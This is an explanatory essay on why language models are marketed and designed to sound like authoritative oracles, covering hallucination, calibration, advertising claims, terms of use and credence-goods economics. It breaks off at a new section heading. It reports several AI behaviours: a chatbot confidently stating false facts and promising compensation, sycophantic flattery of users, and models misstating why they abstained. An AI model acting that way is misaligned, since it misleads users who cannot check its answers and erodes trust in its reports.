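# Commercial incentives to present language models as authoritative oracles

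## What presenting a model as an oracle means

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to text. Companies sell access to these models through chatbots, search engines and office software, and many customers use them to get answers to questions. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information. An oracle is a source that people consult for answers they cannot easily check themselves. A chatbot fills this role when someone asks it about a tax rule or a drug interaction, because that person usually has no quick way to check the reply.

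Companies that make language models know that their models sometimes state falsehoods confidently. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledges this in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). People disagree about why the products still sound like experts. One explanation is that companies benefit commercially from authoritative presentation, meaning any wording, design or advertising that leads a user to treat a model's answers as those of a reliable expert.

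According to Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, a man in China used a chatbot in June 2025 to look up a university for his sibling's college application, and it gave the wrong location for a main campus. When he objected, it generated the sentence "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (about US$14,400) and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The answer changed only after he supplied official admissions documents, and he later sued and lost. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports instead that the campus did not exist and that the chatbot offered the money after he had presented his evidence. In both accounts, the chatbot expressed no doubt about the false answer, even when the user objected.

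### How a model produces text

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of writing. Nobody labels the statements in that writing as true or false. According to OpenAI, the model gets only positive examples of fluent language.

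Large models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns they can learn. A particular person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model whose training text rarely or never included the date can only produce a plausible one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that some errors of this kind would arise even from error-free training text. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because he was born in autumn.

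Fluency therefore shows only that a sentence resembles other sentences. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied small models that had received no training beyond this first stage. When they gave GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, the opening words "The population of Mars is approximately", it continued with 6.6 billion people and a density of 4.16 per square kilometre. The density makes the answer look researched, but the model produced it by the same process as the population figure.

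In ordinary conversation, people expect a speaker to assert only what the speaker believes and has some evidence for, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) suggests that this norm helps explain why AI answers are compelling. A human witness's confidence is at least weak evidence of knowledge, so readers are poorly prepared for a language model, which can produce confident sentences without having any knowledge.

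A freshly pretrained model continues text, and may well follow a question with another question. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers typically train it on sample conversations, then ask people to compare pairs of answers, and use those comparisons to build a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a given answer. They then adjust the language model toward answers with high predicted ratings. Post-training can teach a model to write "I don't know", or to guess instead. Vempala (2025), one of Kalai's co-authors, warns in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training which penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error encourages confident guessing. Post-training can also teach a model to use a tone that people like, which is why much of the argument about commercial motives is about this stage.

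### Hallucination, doubt and calibration

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model gives as fact. Researchers sometimes also use the word for errors that contradict the user's prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3. Anyone can catch that mistake by looking at the word. A wrong birthday is a more serious error for an oracle, because the person asking has nothing to compare it with.

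Overreliance means acting on a model's answer when it is wrong, or relying on it more than its accuracy warrants. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. For example, a programmer in a hurry may doubt a piece of generated code but accept it anyway, along with a security hole. The paper also describes "expert mimicry", the use of citations, tidy structure and assertive phrasing that signal authority whether or not the content deserves it.

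A model can signal doubt by hedging, which means wording an answer to mark it as uncertain ("I am not sure, but"), or by abstaining, which means declining to answer. Hedges are imprecise. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports studies in which people used or understood the word "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. Abstention is imprecise too, because it can overlap with hedging. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the research, classifies a reply that professes ignorance and then offers a guess as partial abstention.

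A model that abstains more often is not necessarily more honest. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions that models had answered with "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models then answered about 66% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When asked why they had abstained, the models attributed at least 94.6% of their abstentions to the questions being unanswerable.

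Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to a set of answers, about 80% of them are right. Two models that each get 70 of the same 100 questions right can still differ in calibration if they state different levels of confidence.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50 | 45 |
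| A | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| B | 95% | 100 | 70 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated. A user who double-checks only its 50 less confident answers will catch 25 of its 30 errors. Model B has the same accuracy, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, so the user would have to check most of them to catch 25 errors. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Model A scores 0 and model B scores 25 percentage points. Ulmer and colleagues measured calibration errors of up to 44% in commercial models of 2025, and a single model's calibration error varied considerably with the social setting described in the prompt, even though the questions stayed the same.

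A well-calibrated model's confidence figures can still be useless. A model that attached 70% confidence to every answer would also score 0 in this example, but the figures wouldn't help users decide which answers to check.

### Accuracy, tone and sales claims

People discussing AI reliability often conflate how accurate a model is, how confident it sounds and what its seller says about it, but each can change without the others.

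OpenAI published a comparison of two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores slightly higher on accuracy, but it is far worse for someone using it as an oracle, since about three in four of its answers were false. The newer model isn't a safe source on such questions either, because slightly more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

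A seller can reassure users about a model's reliability while also warning them that it makes errors. Raicu's 2024 column *Certainly, Here is a Blog Post* revisits the announcement with which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The announcement's opening paragraph says the dialogue format lets ChatGPT "admit its mistakes". The warning that it "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" is less prominent, appearing further down under limitations. Li notes that the Hangzhou developer had also published disclaimers about possible inaccuracies, but its product still gave the user a wrong answer in a tone of certainty.

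A model can therefore become more accurate and still be presented as an oracle. If model B improves from 70 right answers in 100 to 85 but still states 95% confidence, its stated confidence is 10 points too high instead of 25. A user who sees fewer errors may also check answers less often, which would offset some of the gain.

### The causal chain

According to the commercial explanation, buyers are more likely to choose, rate highly or keep paying for a product that answers without hesitation. Companies learn this from ratings, usage figures and sales, and adjust their training, design and advertising to match, so the product ends up sounding surer than its accuracy justifies. This can happen without anyone planning to deceive. If users like confident wording, a company that tests two versions of a model and releases the one they prefer will drift toward such wording, even if no one at the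 company ever looked at how the model expresses uncertainty.

Experiments on people offer some evidence of what buyers reward, but a volunteer who prefers a confident answer in a short study has neither paid for it nor suffered from it. The preference also may not last. In research on human speakers reviewed by Ulmer and colleagues, confident speakers persuaded at first but lost credibility once proved wrong, while trust in those who hedged held up better. If users often discovered a chatbot's errors, companies might lose customers by making it sound more certain than it should. Whether users discover those errors is partly a question for economists, who have long studied credence goods, products whose quality buyers cannot judge well even after using them.

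What companies have learned is hardest to observe from outside. The direct evidence is internal documents and published accounts of user testing, and litigation sometimes makes more of it public. Training is easier to study, because researchers can compare a model before and after post-training, or give a reward model the same answer with and without a hedge. These measurements can show that training made a model sound surer, but not why the developers allowed it, since raters may dislike hedges for reasons unrelated to sales. Advertisements, product screens and terms of service are public, and legal cases test whether sellers can back up the promises made in them. Tests of products on sale measure the gap that remains, whatever caused it.

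### Rival explanations

Language models could produce confident falsehoods without any commercial pressure, most obviously because of technical limits. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proof concerns a model that must answer every input correctly, which an abstaining model does not attempt. Technical limits of this sort explain why models make errors, but they are less good at explaining why models state those errors confidently.

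A model's probabilities carry some trace of the gaps in its knowledge. Chen and colleagues trained a model on classical Chinese alone and gave it 92 descriptions of real historical events and 92 of invented ones. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model, averaged 2.39 times higher for the invented events. The text the model then wrote showed no such difference. The perplexity scores for the two groups also overlapped, so a high score could not reliably mark any single statement as false. Turning such a signal into trustworthy hedges takes engineering work, and some of the overconfidence in commercial models may remain because nobody has finished that work. The SimpleQA figures nonetheless suggest that developers have a good deal of control over how often a model guesses. They also count against a simple commercial explanation of overconfidence, since a company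 under heavy competitive pressure released the model that abstained more.

Models may also sound authoritative because they imitate encyclopedias and textbooks, which rarely hedge. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, Japanese models trained on Wikipedia and web pages expressed uncertainty in at most 0.7% of their answers, and English models trained on web text did so in roughly 4%. The classical Chinese model hedged more on familiar questions (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%), apparently because officials in its source texts profess ignorance out of courtesy before answering in detail. The percentages are rough because the models are small and the method counts keywords, but the hedging clearly did not track gaps in the models' knowledge.

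Training after pretraining can also change how certain a model sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared models of the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families at different stages. When prompted to express their certainty, the pretrained versions used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and the versions trained on human ratings used fewer. Training text can explain why a model never learned to hedge at the right moments, but it cannot by itself explain this reversal.

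Users may also just want short answers. Hedges make answers longer, and someone who asks for the capital of Mauritania wants "Nouakchott". *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) notes that praising a model for confident brevity rather than caution changes its mix of hedged and confidently wrong answers on equally difficult tasks. Raicu recounts a related defence from a Google product director. Asked why the company's chatbot did not check its answers before showing them, the director replied that checking was often unnecessary, since people also use the product for poems and emails.

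A preference for brevity is hard to separate from commercial incentives, because buyers also reward short answers. But a preference for brevity should lower the scores of "I'm certain it's" and "I'm not sure, but it's" equally, while a preference for certainty should lower only the second. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues examined scored plain answers highest, confident wording lower and hedges lowest, which fits a mixture of both preferences. Plain answers are not neutral, however, since participants in the same study relied on them about as often as on answers that expressed certainty.

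Finally, the confident tone may be justified. OpenAI states that its newer models hallucinate less, and caveats on every answer would not help the users of a model that is right 99 times in 100. If accuracy explains the tone, stated confidence should rise no faster than accuracy, and it should be lower on the kinds of question where the model still often fails.

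## Advertisements, screens and small print

Companies publish and date their advertisements, launch pages and contracts, so this part of the commercial explanation is the easiest to check. The documents show what a company claimed and what it left out, but rarely why, and they can't show whether customers believed the claims. Marketing teams usually write the advertisements and lawyers write the contracts, so a contradiction between the two may come from a plan to mislead or from two departments doing their jobs.

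### Watson and Bard

IBM sold a machine as an expert adviser years before ChatGPT existed. Its question-answering system Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, on Watson for Oncology, which suggested treatments for individual patients. In IBM's advertising, Watson spoke in the first person. In a 2015 television commercial, it told Bob Dylan that it could read 800 million pages a second.

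In 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz, reporters at the health news site STAT, described internal IBM slides that acknowledged "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations by the company's software. Doctors had trained the system largely on invented patients, so its advice reflected the preferences of a few specialists. In one hypothetical case, a man was already bleeding severely, and the software suggested a drug that can cause dangerous bleeding. The slides also quoted a doctor at a Florida hospital, who complained that it had bought the product for marketing and could not use it for most cases. The hospital had hoped to impress its own patients with the machine, so it was not simply a deceived customer.

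Oncologists could check Watson's advice against what they knew, but most people who consult a chatbot can't do that. Google itself missed an error in an advertisement for its chatbot Bard, which it announced on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The animated advertisement showed someone asking which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but astronomers using a different telescope had taken one in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8% that day, which cut its market value by about $100 billion.

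The timing makes it doubtful that a single hallucination caused that fall, as people often claim. Microsoft had unveiled a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before, and on the day of the fall Google held an event in Paris that disappointed many observers. A week later the independent researcher Dmitri Brereton showed that Microsoft's demonstration had also contained false figures, including some about the finances of the clothing company Gap, but Microsoft's shares had no comparable one-day fall. Investors may have been punishing Google for seeming to lag behind. If so, the episode gave companies a reason to hurry as well as to check their demonstrations.

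Google was embarrassed again in 2025 by an advertisement in which its Gemini model wrote, in a product description for a Wisconsin cheese shop, that Gouda made up 50 to 60% of the world's cheese consumption. Small print in the advertisement described the tool as a creative writing aid that was not intended to be factual. After a blogger challenged the figure, a Google executive argued that it was not a hallucination, because several websites carried it. Google later removed the figure.

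### Experts in every subject

Comparisons with human experts became common in 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the company also advertised it as giving "the best answer, every time". At a press briefing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student. According to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, he then said GPT-5 felt like talking to "an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert".

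Other companies used similar language. When Elon Musk's AI company xAI launched Grok 4 that July, he said that on academic questions it was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions", but conceded that it might sometimes lack common sense. Google advertised "PhD-level reasoning" when it released Gemini 3 in November. Anthropic's marketing was more modest. eWeek's *OpenAI Eyes 60-Second Super Bowl Ad as AI Competition Heats Up* reports that the company presented its Claude models as a "thinking partner", and that its head of brand marketing said the goal was a tool that helps "extend your thinking, rather than outsource your thinking". Microsoft called its Copilot assistant "your everyday AI companion" in a 2024 commercial. A partner or companion sounds more fallible than an expert, but users may not notice the difference when they ask about something like taxes.

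A PhD certifies deep knowledge of a narrow subject, and people who hold one often say so when a question falls outside it. Nobody has that depth of knowledge in every topic, so the claim of PhD-level expertise in any topic is hard to test as stated. OpenAI did publish results to support it, however. GPT-5 pro, the most powerful version, scored 88.4% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. On an internal test of professional tasks from more than 40 occupations, GPT-5 was "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases", which means the experts did better in roughly the other half. That was impressive for a general-purpose program in 2025, but far from the best answer every time.

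The evidence behind such language had become much stronger by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the company introduced it as the most intelligent model in the world and reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. 9to5Mac quotes the company's promise that it would handle demanding professional work with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

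A near-perfect score in mathematics is good evidence of mathematical ability, but a buyer cannot infer from it how often the model gets an obscure date or a local regulation wrong, or whether it expresses doubt when it does. A claim of "accuracy, and judgment" covers those cases too, and a company can advertise it without publishing results for them.

### Farms, tamales and medical records

OpenAI's 2026 campaigns relied less on exam results and more on ordinary customers. Marketing Brew's *OpenAI’s CMO on the brand’s Super Bowl spot, the AI Bowl* (2026) cites a count in which 15 of the 66 advertisements at that year's Super Bowl featured AI. One OpenAI commercial followed Don Sharp and his daughter Rachael, who grow certified seed in South Carolina and use ChatGPT to store crop records, analyse crops and manage irrigation. According to No-Till Farmer, it ran for two and a half minutes and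 aired again during the men's college basketball championship. Another commercial showed the Ortega family expanding their California tamale business. Park Pictures' *Inside OpenAI's Super Bowl Ad Playbook* (2026) describes it as part of a series about real users.

OpenAI gave more detail on an accompanying web page, titled in Japanese *中小企業は ChatGPT でより多くの成果を上げています* (2026) ("Small businesses are achieving more with ChatGPT"). In several of the page's stories, customers who would once have called an expert now ask ChatGPT. Rachael Sharp used to wonder whom to ask about a problem and now thinks she can handle it herself. When a cutting machine broke down at a Nevada scrapyard, the manager, Richard Lane, described the fault to ChatGPT instead of waiting days for a technician.

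In one of the page's sample conversations, a user reports that an oven is displaying "AF23.09 Gas Unit Lock" and asks what to try first. ChatGPT calls the problem "pretty common on gas ovens", says it can usually be fixed without a service call, and lists five things to try. It doesn't ask for the make of the oven or explain what to do if someone smells gas. The advice may well be right, but a customer couldn't tell from its tone whether it is. The page doesn't warn that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Lane comes closest when he says that he doesn't regard AI as the answer to every question, and calls it a partner that helps him find his own answers.

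OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, told Marketing Brew that the strategy was to show real people and make them "the hero of the work". She hoped viewers would feel able to do things they had not thought possible. This is the company's own account of its aims, but it fits the advertisements, most of which are about what users feel able to do. OpenAI's *Introducing the ChatGPT for small business program* (July 2026) made a similar appeal, describing owners who must act as their own accountant and strategist and offering AI as a "force multiplier".

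Advertisers rarely dwell on a product's failures, and a television commercial has little room for caveats. Leaving them out matters more when the product's main purpose is to answer questions and the advertisement shows only good answers. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June 2026, lists many of these promotions in the *Complaint* (2026) and alleges that they fail to disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

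OpenAI was more careful about health. On 7 January, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a dedicated health section of ChatGPT and reported that more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Users can connect their medical records and ask about test results, diets or the trade-offs between insurance plans. OpenAI worked with more than 260 physicians, who commented on model answers over 600,000 times, and described the result as "support that people can trust". The announcement also states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and repeats that it supports clinicians rather than replacing them.

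These caveats are in the main text, but they describe what the product is for, not how reliable it is. The announcement gives no error rate, so a patient cannot learn from it whether ChatGPT reads a blood test correctly 80% or 99% of the time.

### One company's promises and conditions

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* also address many of the same topics as the advertising. The terms are the contract that has governed individual accounts in most of the world outside Europe since 1 January 2026.

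| Subject | Promotion | Warning to users | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" | "ChatGPT can make mistakes" (chat screen) | Output is not "a substitute for professional advice" |
| Reliability | "the best answer, every time" | "Confidence isn't reliability" (help page) | No warranty that the service is accurate or error free |
| Health | "support that people can trust" | "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" (same announcement) | No use of output about a person for medical decisions about them |
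| Work | A farmer handles problems that she once took to others | "a first draft, not a final source" (help page) | The user "must evaluate Output for accuracy" |

Together, these statements describe a useful but fallible tool fairly accurately, but few customers read them all. Millions of people see a Super Bowl commercial, while users have to look for the help page, and most people accept contracts without reading them. Only the chat-screen notice reaches almost everyone who uses the product.

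OpenAI's ban on using output for important decisions is hard to reconcile with its promotion of ChatGPT for health. The contract bars customers from using ChatGPT's output about a person for anything that could have a "legal or material impact" on that person, and its examples include insurance and medical decisions. OpenAI probably had employers, insurers and other outside decision-makers in mind, but the wording does not clearly exempt people who use ChatGPT to make decisions about themselves. The company also invites users to compare insurance plans with ChatGPT's help.

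The contract also leaves most of the cost of an error with the user. Where the law allows, OpenAI limits its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer paid for the service in the preceding 12 months. Someone with a free account could recover at most $100, and someone who had paid $20 a month for a year at most $240. The company excludes indirect losses, such as lost profits.

Much of this language is routine. Software companies disclaimed warranties and capped their liability long before language models existed, so the contract alone is weak evidence of what OpenAI knows about its product. The help page is stronger evidence because OpenAI wrote it specifically about ChatGPT. It warns users that ChatGPT may invent quotations and studies, give overconfident answers to ambiguous questions and present "a single perspective as absolute truth". OpenAI clearly knows about these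 problems and is not hiding them.

OpenAI's competitors also combine promotion with caution. Microsoft presents Copilot as an everyday companion, but its consumer terms, quoted in TechDaily's *AI Companies Warn Users Not to Rely on AI Outputs*, state that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and that users shouldn't rely on it for important advice. The version Microsoft sells to businesses has separate terms. xAI tells users not to rely on its output as the truth, and Google tells them not to rely on its generative AI for medical, legal or financial advice. Anthropic's consumer terms contain the most perceptive warning, that output may be inaccurate even when its detail makes it look accurate.

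None of these documents reveals a motive, but *Introducing GPT‑5* acknowledges that reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, "can come with reductions in user satisfaction". OpenAI had withdrawn an earlier update because it made a model too sycophantic. Despite the risk to user satisfaction, the company cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6% in tests designed to provoke them. The passage concerns flattery, not confidence, but it shows that OpenAI knew that what pleases users can differ from what serves them, and that it was sometimes willing to risk displeasing them.

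### From ten links to one answer

A product's design can also imply expertise. Early web search engines answered a query with a list of pages, so users could see who had published each one and choose among them. In 2014 Google began placing a "featured snippet", a passage copied from a single page, above the list for some queries. The format suited smartphones and especially voice assistants, since reading ten links aloud is impractical. It also made Google appear to endorse that one source. In 2017 the search journalist Danny Sullivan wrote about Google's "one true answer" problem after its home speaker told users that Barack Obama might be planning a coup, a claim taken from a conspiracy website.

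A snippet reproduced a passage that somebody had written. In *Rethinking Search* (2021), Donald Metzler and three Google colleagues proposed replacing the search engine with a single language model that would absorb the documents and compose answers itself. They argued that people with a question would like to consult an expert and settle for a search engine because no expert is available. They acknowledged that the models of the time were "dilettantes" that were prone to hallucinating and couldn't justify their statements by citing documents.

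Chirag Shah and Emily Bender replied in *Situating Search* (2022). Their main objection was that search involves more than retrieving an answer. Someone with a new diagnosis may not yet know what to ask, and learns the vocabulary, the available treatments and the points of disagreement by looking through several sources. A single composed answer removes most of that process. It also hides the source of each statement, so a reader can't tell whether it came from a medical guideline or an advertisement for supplements. Shah and Bender concluded that making search more convenient in this way could weaken people's ability to verify information and keep them from discovering useful things they weren't looking for.

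Google launched AI Overviews for American users in May 2024 with the slogan "Let Google do the searching for you". The feature displays composed answers above the search results. Within two weeks, users were sharing Overviews that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce and eating a small rock every day. The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit and the rock advice from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Most readers would have recognised the joke if they had seen *The Onion*'s name on the result, which is the kind of context that Shah and Bender feared losing.

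A weak point in their argument is that a list of links protects only the people who compare the results. Many searchers open the first result and stop there, and that page may be worse than a composed answer. Shah and Bender also did not measure how often readers of lists avoid errors that readers of single answers accept. They identified what the single-answer format removes, but how much harm this causes depends on how people search and how accurate the answers are.

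Chatbots give the single answer in a conversational voice. Phrases such as "I'd recommend" suggest a speaker with experience and judgement, and OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to feel like "a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence". In the oven reply, "Yep — this one's actually pretty common" sounds like a repairer who has seen the fault many times, although ChatGPT has no such experience. Presentation can add to this impression. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 in ChatGPT with Intelligent UI, which adds visual content and interactive elements to answers. A chart can make an answer easier to understand, but it also makes a wrong answer look as well researched as a right one.

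Citations also signal authority, and are the only one of these features that lets a user check the answer. They help only if the cited page supports the sentence and the user opens it. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested four AI search products in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) and found that citations fully supported only about half of the generated sentences. Those products are now old, but the incentive to skip checking remains. In browsing data from March 2025, the Pew Research Center found that Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Some of the users who didn't click presumably had no need to check, but for the others the citations served mainly as a reason to trust the answer.

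The chat-screen disclaimer has become less informative over time. When ChatGPT launched in 2022, its opening screen had three columns of equal size, headed "Examples", "Capabilities" and "Limitations". Users could read in the third that the program might occasionally generate incorrect information. OpenAI later replaced this with a single line of small type near the question box: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The line is the same whether the user has asked for the capital of France or the safe dose of a drug, so it doesn't help them decide which answers to check.

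### What the companies can say in reply

Companies can fairly respond that they have warned users repeatedly and in plain language. The notice on the chat screen is always visible and easy to understand. OpenAI repeats the message in its guide *Responsible and safe use of AI*. In August 2025, within days of the GPT-5 launch, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, advised people to treat ChatGPT as a "second opinion", according to Dash, in *Use ChatGPT As Second Opinion, Not Primary Source*. Another report of his remarks, *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source*, put GPT-5's error rate at about 10%. A month after the launch, Kalai and colleagues wrote on OpenAI's website that "ChatGPT also hallucinates".

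Turley's advice is sensible, but it assumes that the user already has a first opinion. The farmer who asks ChatGPT why her soybeans look odd may have nobody else to ask at that moment, and OpenAI advertises this as a reason to use the product. Trials could test whether such warnings change what people do.

OpenAI now enables web search by default for all ChatGPT models, so many answers can draw on current pages and link to them. This meets part of Shah and Bender's objection, since users can often see the source, but it doesn't encourage them to compare sources as a list of results does.

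A simple commercial explanation has more trouble accounting for why companies advertise lower error rates. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it prominently told buyers that its earlier models often made things up, which would gain it little if buyers cared only about confident answers. Legal research companies went further and advertised tools as free of hallucinated citations, a claim that researchers later tested. Sellers evidently believe that some customers will pay for accuracy, or at least for a promise of accuracy.

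How companies phrase their accuracy claims matters. In its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5*, OpenAI told customers that the model's answers with web search were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-4o, an older model. It said answers in the slower "thinking" mode were about 80% less likely to contain one than those of o3, an older reasoning model. The accompanying system card, a technical report, also counted errors claim by claim, which gave reductions of 26% and 65%. Both ways of counting are legitimate, and the announcement used the one with the larger numbers.

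A reduction also means little without a starting point. According to the system card, on questions typical of ChatGPT's traffic, 11.6% of GPT-5's ordinary answers and 4.8% of its thinking-mode answers contained at least one major factual error. At those rates, someone who asked ten such questions a day would get slightly more than one answer with a major error daily in the ordinary mode, and about one every two days in the thinking mode.

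## Economic theory and revenue models

A user who gets one answer with a major error every day may never find out which answer it was. Economists studied markets with this problem long before chatbots existed, and their work helps explain when competition rewards honest sellers rather than confident ones.

### Answers as credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, which they can judge only after use. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which buyers cannot judge well even after use. Car repair is the usual example. A driver whose car runs again knows that the fault is gone, but not whether the garage replaced a part that only needed adjusting. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss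 study of seven major operations, which found that the average person was a third more likely to have one than a doctor or a doctor's relative. This gap is what one would expect if surgeons recommend fewer operations to people who can judge the advice, though doctors may simply dislike surgery.

Many chatbot answers are credence goods, whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after using them. Someone who asks whether two drugs interact, takes both and feels fine has learned little, because a dangerous combination may harm only one patient in a hundred. Someone who asks about a tax deduction may not find out for years, if ever, that the answer was wrong. Other answers are experience goods, whose quality becomes clear with use, as when code crashes or a restaurant turns out to be closed. A chatbot company sells both kinds in the same text box and tone, so a user who has seen the chatbot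 do well on questions they can check may also trust it on those they can't.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe several ways an expert can exploit an ignorant customer. A garage can do too little work, do too much, or charge for work it never did. A chatbot company does too little when its model guesses the answer to a question that needed a web search or longer reasoning. The company saves computing power, and the customer sees a fluent answer either way.

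According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, competition can keep experts honest if customers are alike, if it is much cheaper to have the same expert diagnose and fix the problem, and if either customers can verify what the expert did, as when a mechanic hands over the old part, or the expert is liable for inadequate work. Chatbot users have little of either protection, because they can't see how thoroughly a model checked its answer and the contracts leave most of the cost of errors with them. But competition doesn't always prevent fraud. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) proved that some fraud always persists in a market with two repairers whose customers differ in how much they mind waiting or seeking a second opinion.

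The comparison with a garage is imperfect because a dishonest mechanic knows that the part he replaced was fine, whereas a chatbot company usually knows only roughly how many of its answers are wrong, not which ones. The company can report this error rate honestly and spend money to lower it, so the theory of disclosure is at least as relevant as the theory of fraud.

### The case for voluntary disclosure

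Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), argued that sellers will disclose the quality of their products even if no law requires it. Suppose four companies sell chatbots with error rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 30%, and none publishes its rate. Buyers who know the four rates, but not which company has which, expect 15% from each. The two best companies are better than buyers assume, so they publish. Buyers now expect 22.5% from the two silent companies, which gives the 15% company a reason to publish too. The last company gains nothing from silence, because buyers can infer that it is the worst.

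Economists call this process unravelling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind it, and several fit chatbots badly.

One assumption is that products differ along a single scale of quality, whereas a language model can be excellent at mathematics and poor at local regulations. Another is that sellers know their own quality and can prove it for free. OpenAI has estimated error rates on questions typical of ChatGPT's traffic, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement without access to users' conversations. Forcing companies to publish everything they find could backfire, because a company can avoid bad results by testing less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects.

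Buyers also have to know how good the products on the market are in general. Otherwise, one seller's disclosure can alarm them about the whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette company wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. Likewise, a chatbot company that advertised a 5% error rate might reassure some buyers and frighten others who had assumed the rate was close to zero.

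The most direct evidence is against the assumption that buyers treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number and could reveal it or say nothing, and a receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers for more accurate ones. Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes, and senders on average predicted this accurately. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback on answers they can't check.

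Shoppers behave in a similar way. *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers* (Ispano and Schwardmann, 2016) discusses Alan Mathios's 2000 study of salad dressings. Producers knew the fat content and could print it on the label at almost no cost, but many left it off, and not only on the fattiest dressings.

AI companies voluntarily publish a great deal, including some unflattering figures. OpenAI put relative improvements in its launch announcement for GPT-5 and the absolute error rates in a technical report that few customers read. This is about what one would expect if most buyers don't ask why a number is missing, but companies in many industries also advertise this way.

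### Hidden flaws under competition

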